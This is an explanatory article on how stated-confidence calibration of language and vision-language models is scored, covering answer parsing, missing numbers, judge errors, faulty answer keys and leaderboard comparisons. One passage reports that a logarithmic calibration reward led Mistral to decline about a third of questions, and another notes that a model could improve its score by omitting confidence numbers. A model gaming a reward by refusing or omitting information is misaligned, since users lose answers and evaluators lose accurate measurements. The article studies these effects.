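A calibration score needs two values from each response: the stated confidence as a fraction, and a 1 or 0 for whether the answer is right. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a judge model extracts both. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and gave it the question, the full response and the correct answer. For the museum response, it might return this:

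```
extracted_final_answer: 30,000
reasoning: The response gives 30,000, but the correct answer is 26,000.
correct: no
confidence: 90
```

A program then divides 90 by 100 and stores the pair (0.90, 0). These fields are always present because the judge uses structured decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required layout. The model under test has no such constraint and can leave out any line.

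### Finding the answer

Many researchers use a fixed text pattern instead of a judge. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it only finds answers in the expected format. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) asked five open models text-only maths questions and told them to write the final number after "####". DeepSeek-R1-8B got 65% of GSM8K right by this measure, compared with 82% for a Llama model of the same size. DeepSeek's developers had trained their model to put answers inside `\boxed{}` instead, and the researchers think this mismatch is the main reason it scored below its published results. They did not test this, for example by searching the same responses for both markers.

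The study used token probabilities, but a mismatch affects stated confidence in the same way. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and always states 90% confidence, so its ECE is 0.10. If the parser misses 15 of the right answers because of where the model writes them, measured accuracy falls to 65% and the ECE rises to 0.25, which makes the model look much more overconfident than it is.

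One remedy is to score responses twice, once with strict parsing and once with parsing that tolerates format errors. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, part of the documentation for a medical-image benchmark, describes reports with a column for each. The difference between the columns shows how much of a low score comes from the format.

The judge in *Humanity's Last Exam* can accept an answer in any format. If it finds no exact final answer, it records "None", which is ambiguous because "none" can also be a correct answer. For this reason, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), a text-only study, does not count a bare "none" as a refusal.

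### Finding the number and converting it

A response can contain more than one confidence value. The prompts that Xuan and colleagues used for some of their image problems end with a sample response at 80% confidence. If a model copies this sample into its trace before answering, a parser that takes the first confidence field will record 80%, even if the model states a different value at the end.

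Errors in converting the scale are harder to notice because the result still looks like a probability. *Not One Belief* (2026), a text-only study, reports that confidences in an older output file had been divided by 100 when they were already between 0 and 1. This made every confidence almost zero, so the ECE at the first of two turns was 0.582, close to the accuracy of 0.59, instead of the correct 0.50.

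The error made that model look worse because it was underconfident, but it would make an overconfident model look better. If a model is right 20% of the time and always states 60%, its ECE is 0.40, but dividing by 100 twice turns 60% into 0.6% and lowers the ECE to 0.194. Checking that the average stored confidence is plausible would catch the error.

Averaging repeated runs of the same question can also cause errors. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code, includes its own version of the benchmark by Phan and colleagues. Until December 2025, this version stored the confidence in a place that the averaging code did not read, so the calibration error could be wrong. Averaging also changes what the score measures. A wrong answer at 90% confidence and a right one at 10% average to half right at 50% confidence, which looks perfectly calibrated.

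### The rule of 100

Sometimes a response contains no confidence score, perhaps because the model refused, omitted the confidence line or ran out of tokens while reasoning. For these cases, the judge prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* includes the instruction "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available."

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time, which gives an ECE of 0.40. If 10% of the responses instead lack a number but are right as often as the others, the judge records 100% confidence for each of them. The gap between confidence and accuracy for those responses is 0.80, so the ECE rises to 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44. If 30% lack a number, it is 0.52. The RMS error, which the benchmark reports, rises from 0.40 to 0.46 and 0.55 in the same two cases. Failing to follow the format therefore adds to the measured overconfidence, although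 the model never stated more than 60%.

The rule has some justification, since a user who receives an answer without a confidence may take it at face value. It also prevents a model from improving its score on hard questions by leaving the number out. But on easy questions the rule can reward missing numbers. A model that is right 97% of the time and always states 84% has an ECE of 0.13, which falls to 0.12 if 10% of the numbers are missing. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports about this accuracy and average confidence for o3 on GSM8K, using the same pipeline.

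The stored data also doesn't show how often the rule was applied, because a missing number is recorded the same way as a stated 100%. Han and colleagues found that two other models, o1 and o3-mini, tended to state 100% on nearly every GSM8K question. For models like these, readers can't tell from the stored confidences alone whether any numbers were missing.

### Other ways to treat missing numbers

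Researchers can also drop responses that lack a confidence number, fill in a typical value or record a confidence of 0. The table shows each rule applied to the same 1,000 responses, 30% of which have no number. In the last two columns, every response without a number is wrong, as it would be if the model had run out of tokens before answering. Overall accuracy is 20% throughout.

| Treatment of missing numbers | ECE, missing as accurate as the rest | ECE, missing all wrong | AUROC, missing all wrong |
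|---|---|---|---|
| Record 100% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fill in the median, 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Drop the response | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Record 0% | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

In the last two columns, the same responses can give an ECE of 0.22 or 0.52, and an AUROC well above or well below chance, depending on how missing numbers are handled. When the responses without a number are all wrong, dropping them lowers the ECE to 0.31, because accuracy on the remaining 700 is 29%. Recording them as 0% confidence makes the model appear to have recognised its failures.

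Text-only studies use all of these alternatives. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* records a missing confidence as 0. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) drops responses that lack one and checks the effect of filling in the median for the same problem instead. There, 27% of the confidences on a 0–100 scale were missing, although the parser failed to find an answer in fewer than 1% of responses. The researchers asked for the confidence in a separate call, so a model could answer correctly and still fail to give a number. A missing rate of 30% is therefore realistic for some models and prompts.

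Another approach is to exclude a model's results on a dataset if too many numbers are missing. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) requires a number in at least 80% of responses. Changing this threshold to 70% or 90% moved the models' average overconfidence by at most 0.02, so the choice of threshold mattered little. However, the results that passed still left out the responses without numbers. In the example above, if 20% of the numbers were missing, the ECE would be 0.48 under the rule of 100 and 0.40 if those responses were dropped.

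*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) excludes results with more than 30% of responses unreadable. It treats unreadable responses in the remaining results as missing at random, which roughly means that failures don't depend on the missing confidence itself. This assumption is doubtful for reasoning models, which are more likely to run out of tokens on hard questions, but it made little difference in this study. On average, 91.7% of the readable confidences were 95% or higher, compared with 92.7% in a check that also counted the failures.

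Missing numbers also complicate comparisons between methods. In one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues had stated confidences for 1,166 responses but about 2,400 values for each of their two other confidence measures. To compare all three on the same questions, they used only the 842 questions where every measure was available. The result may not hold for the questions left out.

The safest option is to store a missing number as a blank, report how many are missing, and give the score both with and without those responses. Readers can then apply whichever rule suits their purpose.

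### Refusals

A refusal differs from a formatting failure because the model may be right to decline. If a missing confidence is recorded as 100%, a response of "I don't know" with no number is scored as a fully confident wrong answer and receives the worst possible Brier penalty, 1. The same response with "Confidence: 0%" added receives a penalty of 0, although the user learns much the same thing from both.

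A grader for the same benchmark, from the Stanford group Hazy Research, treats these cases differently. It labels an empty response "not attempted" and counts it as not correct, without assigning a confidence.

Xuan and colleagues calculate ECE only over attempted questions when they test factual knowledge about images. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) does the same for text-only questions. This avoids inventing a confidence for a refusal, but it can make models hard to compare, because each model is scored only on the questions it answered.

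Xuan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B may show this. The model's average confidence, again estimated by adding accuracy and ECE, is between 86% and 91% on their other general benchmarks. On the factual questions, accuracy was 32.2% and ECE was 0.252, which add up to only 57%. One explanation is that accuracy was calculated over all the questions and ECE over only the attempted ones. If the model's average confidence was still about 88%, it would have been right on 63% of the questions it attempted. It would then have attempted about half of them all. The results table doesn't give the number of attempts, which is needed to check this.

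Training can also encourage refusals. One method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses a logarithmic penalty that can give a refusal at 0% confidence a higher reward than an honest attempt, as with the deliberately wrong answer discussed earlier. After this training, the text-only model Mistral declined 34.5% of the questions in one dataset and 27.6% in another. Before training, it declined at most 1.7%.

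### Preventing missing numbers

Developers can make missing numbers less common by rewarding valid formats during training, as in CALIBER, but training doesn't guarantee a valid response. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* tested models trained with RLCR, and up to 5.9% of the responses in a single test had no readable number.

Constrained decoding is a stricter method that applies the judge's structured decoding to the model under test, so that only digits can follow the confidence label. But it can also force the model to give a number when it would otherwise have written something else. Suppose the next token has a 70% probability of starting a refusal, a 20% probability of being "9" and a 10% probability of being "5". Blocking the refusal raises the probability of "9" to 67%, and the response doesn't show that the model was likely to decline.

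The constraint also has to leave room for the reasoning trace. If it applies from the first token and the schema has no reasoning field, the model must answer without visible reasoning. If the model uses up its token limit while reasoning, it still never reaches the confidence field. Reserving tokens for the final fields would solve this, but the model might have to answer before it has finished reasoning.

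### Errors by the judge

Even when every confidence number has been extracted, the calibration score also depends on how answers are marked. The judge in *Humanity's Last Exam* accepts numerical answers within "a small margin of error", but has no definition of "small". According to the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses the grading method of Phan and colleagues, other judge models and prompts may treat such edge cases differently, and researchers should document the ones they use. MedVision's software labels every judgement with the exact prompt and token limit used to produce it, and does not combine judgements with different labels.

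Image questions create another difficulty because the judge, o3-mini, can't read images. It can usually compare the answer with the key from the text alone. But if the key is "the red line" and the answer is "Line B", it would need the chart to determine whether they match.

The judge's prompt for extracting the model's answer also includes the correct answer, which could influence what the judge extracts when a response mentions several candidates. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated extraction from comparison when checking the benchmark's questions. One prompt extracted the answer from the response alone, and another compared it with the correct answer.

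We can calculate how much a judge's mistakes distort accuracy. Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy, $q_1$ the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The measured accuracy is, on average,

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

If the true accuracy is 20% and the judge grades 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. The judge's mistakes raise the measured accuracy here because there are four times as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that always states 60% confidence would then have an ECE of 0.34 instead of 0.40.

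Solving the equation for the true accuracy gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

which recovers 0.16 / 0.8 = 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this kind of bias using a sample of answers marked by people. Correcting an ECE takes more work, because the judge's error rates may vary with the stated confidence. A fluent, confident response might be more likely to get a wrong answer accepted, for example. The human-marked sample would then have to be large enough to estimate the error rates at each confidence level.

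### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect judge marks a right answer wrong, and the model is penalised for justified confidence. For example, if a model states 95% confidence in a right answer, its Brier penalty should be 0.0025, but a wrong key raises it to 0.9025.

Phan and colleagues estimate an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for their public questions, based on an audit of 200 questions. In a biology, chemistry and health subset, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since the reviewer may be mistaken.

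If 15.4% of the answer keys were wrong and never matched the model's answers, only 0.9 × 0.846 = 76% of answers with a true 90% chance of being right would be marked right. A perfectly calibrated model would appear overconfident by 14 percentage points on these answers, but by only 3 points on answers with a true 20% chance. Wrong keys therefore worsen the scores of justifiably confident models the most.

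The benchmark's selection process may have let in more wrong answer keys. A question went to review only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked as failing when the key is wrong. Reviewers also weren't expected to check a full solution if this would take more than five minutes. Later audits and a public error-reporting programme removed some of the mistakes, and the benchmark's makers now maintain a regularly corrected version called HLE-Rolling.

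Zhai and colleagues had experts check and repair the original 2,500 questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the reference solution, which isn't used in scoring. They then tested models on the text-only questions. On those where they had changed the question or the answer key, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. Across all the text-only questions, its accuracy rose by 10 points and its calibration error fell from 45% to 36%. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, a 38-point rise on the changed ones and a 10-point rise overall imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a changed question or key.

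Most of the improvement in calibration comes from marking more answers right, as the 35-point fall in calibration error on the changed questions is close to the rise in accuracy. The models' stated confidence also responded somewhat to the flaws. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question wording, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. Their repair process used answers from several models as evidence, so some new answer keys may favour answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

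## How well do multimodal models' stated confidences match their accuracy?

Early vision-language models were mostly overconfident. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision difficult questions about 39 images, including some that involved counting objects. Both models had high calibration error and were usually overconfident. They were also poorly calibrated when asked for a range that should contain the right number 95% of the time. The paper also introduced net calibration error, which shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

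### Ten models on the same questions

In 2025, Xuan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, giving ten models the same questions about images and videos. Five were instruction-tuned models without special training in reasoning, and three reasoned in text. The other two, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, could also work with the image while reasoning. All ten are now well behind the best models. The table shows results for seven of the ten on the university-level questions of MMMU-Pro and the visual maths problems of MathVision.

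| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | MMMU-Pro: ECE | MathVision: accuracy | MathVision: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 55.2% | 0.312 | 39.6% | 0.427 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| InternVL3 78B | 55.1% | 0.387 | 34.2% | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |

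Most of these models seem to have stated almost the same confidence on MMMU-Pro and MathVision. Their calibration curves for MathVision show overconfidence at most confidence levels, so adding accuracy and ECE gives a reasonable estimate of average confidence. For GPT-4.1, the estimate is about 97% on both benchmarks, although its accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision. For o1, it is 95% on MMMU-Pro and 96% on MathVision. For the nine models other than o3, accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower on MathVision, but estimated confidence differed by at most 6 points and was higher on MathVision for six of them.

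The exception was o3, whose average confidence was lower on MathVision's harder questions than on MMMU-Pro. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so o3's average was at least 69.0% on MMMU-Pro and at most 67.1% on MathVision. If o3 was overconfident on both, its confidence fell by less than its accuracy.

The video results show the difference between models more clearly because accuracy was almost equal, so the gap in ECE comes from the models' stated confidences. On the hardest part of a video benchmark, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4.1 all got between 39% and 42% right, but their ECEs were 0.092, 0.293, 0.470 and 0.549, respectively. GPT-4.1's estimated average confidence was 96%, while o3's was at most 51%.

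The MathVista results are harder to trust. Every model, from o3 to a small version of the open model Kimi-VL, scored between 42% and 50%. Welch and colleagues measured 63.6% on the same benchmark for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which is also small. If the grading marked many right answers wrong, the MathVista ECEs are too high, including the 0.242 for o3 mentioned earlier.

Xuan and colleagues' main tables don't report AUROC, so they don't show how well a user could pick out o3's wrong answers.

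### The same question as an image or as text

MMMU-Pro has a second version in which the whole question is part of the image and the model receives no separate text. In the museum example, the question would be printed above the chart. Accuracy and calibration both got worse in this version, even for o3 and o4-mini, though these two remained the best calibrated. All five instruction-tuned models had ECEs above 0.4, whereas three had been below that on the ordinary version. The lower accuracy alone probably explains part of the increase in ECE.

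Xuan and colleagues also used IsoBench, a benchmark that presents the same content in two forms. A function can appear as a graph or a formula, and a chess position as a picture or a list of moves. The table gives the ECE of o3 and o1 for each subject.

| Subject | o3: image | o3: text | o1: image | o1: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| Games | 0.162 | 0.106 | 0.522 | 0.425 |
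| Science | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.033 |
| Algorithms | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.223 | 0.022 |
| All questions | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.265 | 0.109 |

For o1, calibration was worse with images in every subject. The other models were also worse calibrated overall with images, except o3, which had a lower overall ECE with images.

The reversal for o3 probably comes from pooling the subjects. Its overall ECE with images is lower than in three of the four subjects, which can happen when errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on two equally large groups of questions and gets 95% of one group and 65% of the other right. Each group has an ECE of 0.15, but the pooled ECE is 0. The simple average of o3's four subject scores is about 0.095 for both images and text, so o3 seems to have been about equally well calibrated on both.

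The near-perfect scores for text mathematics also need careful interpretation, because written formulas are easy for these models. A model that states 99% on every question and gets 99% right has an ECE of 0, but the same habit produces a large error on images, where accuracy is lower. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 on the text version of the mathematics questions. On the image version, it solved 60.3% and had an ECE of 0.353, which implies an average confidence of about 96%. The model may have been no better at judging its own answers on text, where it had far fewer mistakes to detect.

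Models had the most trouble with the games category. State-of-the-art models solved fewer than 10% of the chess puzzles, and only o3 was even moderately well calibrated on them.

### Does reasoning with images improve calibration?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration. Their evidence is that o3 and o4-mini had the two lowest ECEs on all five general benchmarks, including each part of the video benchmark. But these are only two models, both from OpenAI, which may have changed many other things between o1 and these newer models. The researchers acknowledge that they can't compare different model families or find out why these closed models did better.

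o3 and o4-mini also differ a lot in calibration. On MathVision, o4-mini's ECE was 0.327, about three times o3's and closer to o1's 0.447. This suggests that working with the image is not enough to produce good calibration.

A large part of o3's advantage remains without images. On games in the text version of IsoBench, o3 had an ECE of 0.106, compared with 0.425 for o1. Han and colleagues' text-only results fit this, since o3 stated lower numbers than o1 on easy maths questions. It seems more likely that o3 is generally more willing to state lower numbers, with or without an image. Training on images could still have caused this, with the effect carrying over to text. Running one model with its image tools switched on and off would be a better test.

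The evidence that text reasoning improves calibration is also weak. Kimi-VL comes in an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version of the same size. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version had a lower ECE (0.433 against 0.492), but its accuracy was 6.5 points higher, which accounts for the whole difference. Estimated average confidence was about 88% for both versions. On factual questions about images, the reasoning version had a higher ECE (0.476 against 0.421).

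### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Token probabilities, where they are available, are the obvious alternative to stated confidences. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on six multiple-choice benchmarks with images, using five small open models as well as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

The models gave a single option label and a probability for every option. The token confidence is the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1. The stated confidence is the number the model wrote for the option with the highest token probability. If the token probabilities favour C, the stated confidence is the number written next to C, even when the model wrote a higher one next to B. This could make stated confidence look worse than grading the option with the highest stated number would.

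These are the results for five of the models on MMStar, a general image benchmark:

| Model | ECE: token | ECE: stated | AUROC: token | AUROC: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.740 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.191 | 0.658 | 0.619 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.704 | 0.645 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.171 | 0.269 | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.123 | 0.293 | 0.683 | 0.439 |

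Token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidences did for every model on MMStar and on two other general benchmarks, MMBench and ConBench. Stated confidences were better calibrated, with lower ECE, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all three benchmarks, but token probabilities usually were for the open models. A GPT-4o user deciding which answers to check would therefore have done better with the token probabilities, even though the stated confidences were closer to the model's accuracy on average.

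This advantage may not carry over to multimodal reasoning models. Dang and colleagues asked for the label directly, without the reasoning traces that made token probabilities unreliable in Welch and colleagues' tests.

The ranking was also reversed on MMMU-Pro, where stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.78 for four of the open models, compared with 0.32 to 0.57 for token probabilities. But stated confidence was unreliable there too. About 81% of the answers for which GPT-4o stated the highest confidence were wrong, compared with about 67% of all its answers.

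Some of the paper's other results probably reflect errors in the data. The main results table leaves out accuracy, but it can be recovered from another measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. The paper gives this area both as a raw value $A$ and as a value $N$ rescaled against random ranking. Random ranking gives an area equal to the accuracy $a$, so

$$N = \frac{A-a}{1-a}, \qquad a = \frac{A-N}{1-N}$$

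For GPT-4o on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, $A$ is 0.237 and $N$ is 0.037, which gives an accuracy of 21%. The same calculation gives 76% to 82% for the five small open models. GPT-4o is unlikely to be that much worse, so the software may have matched its option labels to the wrong answers. Dang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's token ECE of 0.549 on this benchmark to the difficulty of the task.

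They also describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B as severely overconfident on MMBench, where its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.376. But the recovered accuracy is 88%, and a model that is wrong 12% of the time can be overconfident by at most 12 points on average. At least two thirds of the calibration error must therefore come from underconfidence. Some of that underconfidence could come from missing confidence values, which the researchers recorded as 50%, far below the model's accuracy.

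Dang and colleagues then trained a small statistical model to combine the token and stated confidences, and adjusted its average output to match accuracy. This lowered ECE in most cases but did not reliably improve how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, matching the average removed most of the overconfidence, and ECE fell to 0.024 from 0.419, the better of the two original values. However, AUROC was 0.605, down from 0.704 for stated confidence alone.

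Larger closed models did better on easy questions. The stated confidences of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 had ECEs of about 0.04 to 0.05 on MMBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the highest AUROC on nearly all the benchmarks.

### Humanity's Last Exam from 2025 to 2026

Humanity's Last Exam provides the longest record of stated confidence in leading models, but only about 14% of its questions need an image. If a model's confidence rose by 20 points on those questions and stayed the same on the rest, its average confidence would rise by less than 3 points. The scores below are therefore weak evidence about confidence on image questions.

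When the benchmark came out in early 2025, Phan and colleagues found that every model they tested had very low accuracy and very high confidence. The low accuracy was partly by design, because of how they had selected the questions. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, has since published results for newer models on a leaderboard that uses the same method. The calibration error is the RMS error in percentage points.

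| Model | Results from | Accuracy | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Release, 2025 | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Release, 2025 | 4.1% | 84 |
| o1 | Release, 2025 | 8.0% | 83 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 |

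Calibration errors have fallen a lot, but higher accuracy could explain much of the drop. From o1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 38 points and the RMS error fell by 33.

Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative. By May 2026, the leaderboard for Phan and colleagues' benchmark listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 46.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 51, slightly different from its February result. GPT-5.4 Pro was only 2 points less accurate, but its calibration error was 13 points lower. The small gap in accuracy can't explain that difference, so GPT-5.4 Pro's stated confidences must have matched its results better.

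Models with similar accuracy already differed widely in calibration error in August 2025, when Scale AI's leaderboard listed one model with 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34, and another with 21.6% accuracy and an error of 72. The differences were still large in late November 2026. The top entry then had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. The second and third entries had 46.5% and 46.4% accuracy, but their errors were 20 and 51. The error of 20 was the lowest on the board, though still far from good calibration. The board gives a margin of error for accuracy, about 2 points for these models, but none for calibration error.

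People also use these scores to compare the safety of models. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a risk index from the Center for AI Safety that averages six tests of high-risk behaviour. One of the six is miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam, and the center is one of that benchmark's two main creators. A model could therefore improve its risk score by answering more questions correctly, without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

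Published results for many of the newest models include only accuracy. In July 2026, the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reported accuracies of 45.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46.8% for Claude Fable 5, but did not report calibration error for either. The November leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 46.1% accuracy and also omits its calibration error.

The same is true of the strongest models of autumn 2026 on HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question subset that the benchmark's creators released in September. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% of these questions right, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. Without the models' stated confidences, these scores don't show whether the models can tell which of their answers are wrong.

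## When can two models' calibration scores be compared?

Suppose two models state 90% confidence in every answer, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 30%. The first has an ECE of 0 and the second has an ECE of 0.60. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 because their stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their ECEs differ only because their accuracies differ.

The ranking of real models can also reverse when the questions change. Han and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam and on the easy maths questions of GSM8K. On the exam, o3 had an RMS error of 34 points and o1 had 83. On GSM8K, where both models were right more than 96% of the time, o3 had an error of 24 points and o1, which stated 100% confidence almost every time, had an error of only 4. Neither result alone shows which model is better calibrated.

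### A limit on average confidence

Many published tables give accuracy and calibration error but leave out average confidence. An upper limit on it follows from the other two. If $\bar c$ is the average confidence and $a$ the accuracy, then $\bar c - a$ is the weighted sum of the gaps in all the bins, with positive and negative gaps partly cancelling. The ECE adds up the same gaps without letting them cancel, and the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE. So if every answer enters the sum,

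$$\bar c - a \le \text{ECE} \le \text{RMS}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \bar c \le a + \text{RMS}$$

On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 had 8.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 83, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 45.9% accuracy and an error of 50. The lower error is not, by itself, evidence that the newer model is better at judging its answers. A model's average confidence should be at most its accuracy plus its error, which is 91% for o1 and 96% for Gemini. Either model would get the same error if it kept its accuracy but stated that maximum confidence for every answer.

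An upper limit on average confidence is more informative when it is low. GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 38, so its average confidence was at most about 82%. That is a real drop from the confidence levels above 90% that o1 stated, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 Pro was less confident on the questions it got wrong.

Han and colleagues did publish average confidences, but these are inconsistent with the limit. The table compares each reported error with the smallest error possible given the model's average confidence and accuracy. The last column shows the error Han and colleagues got when they replaced each model's confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100.

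| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Smallest possible error | Reported error | Random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 59 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% | 96% | 83 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85 | 83 | 45 |

Rounding can explain the mismatch for o3 but not for the other three models. Some answers, probably highly confident ones, must be missing from the sum. For example, the program might sort the 2,500 answers from least to most confident, split them into groups of 100 and stop before adding the last group. If o1 had stated 93% confidence every time, leaving out that group would give an error of 0.85 × √0.96 = 0.83, as reported. The evaluation code is public, so anyone recomputing these scores can check whether it counts every group. If it does leave out the 100 most confident answers, the limit rises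 from 96% to about 99% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and to about 86% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

The random baseline is useful because it also depends on accuracy. Confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no relation to the answers, have an RMS error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

This is 51 at o1's accuracy and 41 at o3's, again higher than the reported 45 and 36. Leaving out the top 100 answers would only lower the 51 and 41 to 48 and 38, so it may not fully explain the difference.

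A low calibration error is weak evidence that a model can assess its own answers, because random confidences can also produce one. At 46% accuracy, they would have an error of 29. On the November 2026 leaderboard for Phan and colleagues' benchmark, 14 entries have an accuracy above 25% and a published calibration error. Only one of them, with an error of 20, does better than random confidences would at the same accuracy. This doesn't make random confidences more useful than the models' own. Their error is low because they average 50%, which happens to be near the leading models' accuracy, and their AUROC of 0.5 means they don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

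### Questions chosen because models failed them

Of more than 70,000 questions submitted to Phan and colleagues, only about 13,000 were difficult enough for leading models to reach human review.

Keeping only the questions a model got wrong can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half at 90% confidence and half at 50%, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence. It gets 50 of the 90% questions and 250 of the 50% questions wrong. If a benchmark keeps only those 300 questions, the model's average confidence on them is 57% and its accuracy is 0%, so its ECE is 0.57.

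A second model with the same abilities but unrelated mistakes would stay perfectly calibrated on the same 300 questions, because the filtering does not depend on whether its answers are right. Real models share many mistakes, so a newer model will fall somewhere between these two cases. The filter therefore worsens calibration scores most for the models used in the filtering, which makes later models look better calibrated by comparison even if they are no better at judging their own answers.

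Calibration scores are also hard to compare when a benchmark's questions change. In the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, the organisers replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. A model whose confidence stayed the same would get a higher calibration error on the new version.

Image benchmarks use filters too. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that a model could solve from the text alone, as *VL-Calibration* notes. This makes it a better test of vision, but without those questions, a model that bases its confidence on how familiar the text looks will seem more overconfident than it would on an unfiltered set. A clinic needs to know how well calibrated a model is on the clinic's own images, which nobody selected for being difficult for AI models.

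### Does calibration error measure hallucination?

The exam's leaderboard describes calibration errors above 80%, paired with accuracy below 10%, as strong evidence of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) object to this use of calibration error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so a model hallucinates only when it gives a false answer. A model that answered every question wrongly at 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 0, while one that answered every question correctly at 0% confidence would have the largest possible error without ever hallucinating.

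A well-calibrated model can still give users false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of one of its authors and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. If it had added "Confidence: 1%" each time, it would have been well calibrated, but a user would still have received three false birthdays. "I don't know" would have been a better answer, but most benchmarks give it no more credit than a wrong guess.

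They also prove that calibration can't prevent errors in a base model, which is a model that has only learned to predict text. Let $\text{err}$ be the share of its output that is false, and let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be how often it is wrong when used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. If there are $|V|$ valid statements and $|E|$ plausible false ones, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

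where $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second term is about 0.003. If the model sorts 40% of birthday statements wrongly and $\delta$ is 0.02, at least 78% of the birthdays it produces will be false. Better calibration makes $\delta$ smaller, which raises this minimum. The theorem is about the probabilities the model gives to text, not about the confidence it states, but it shows that a well-calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods.

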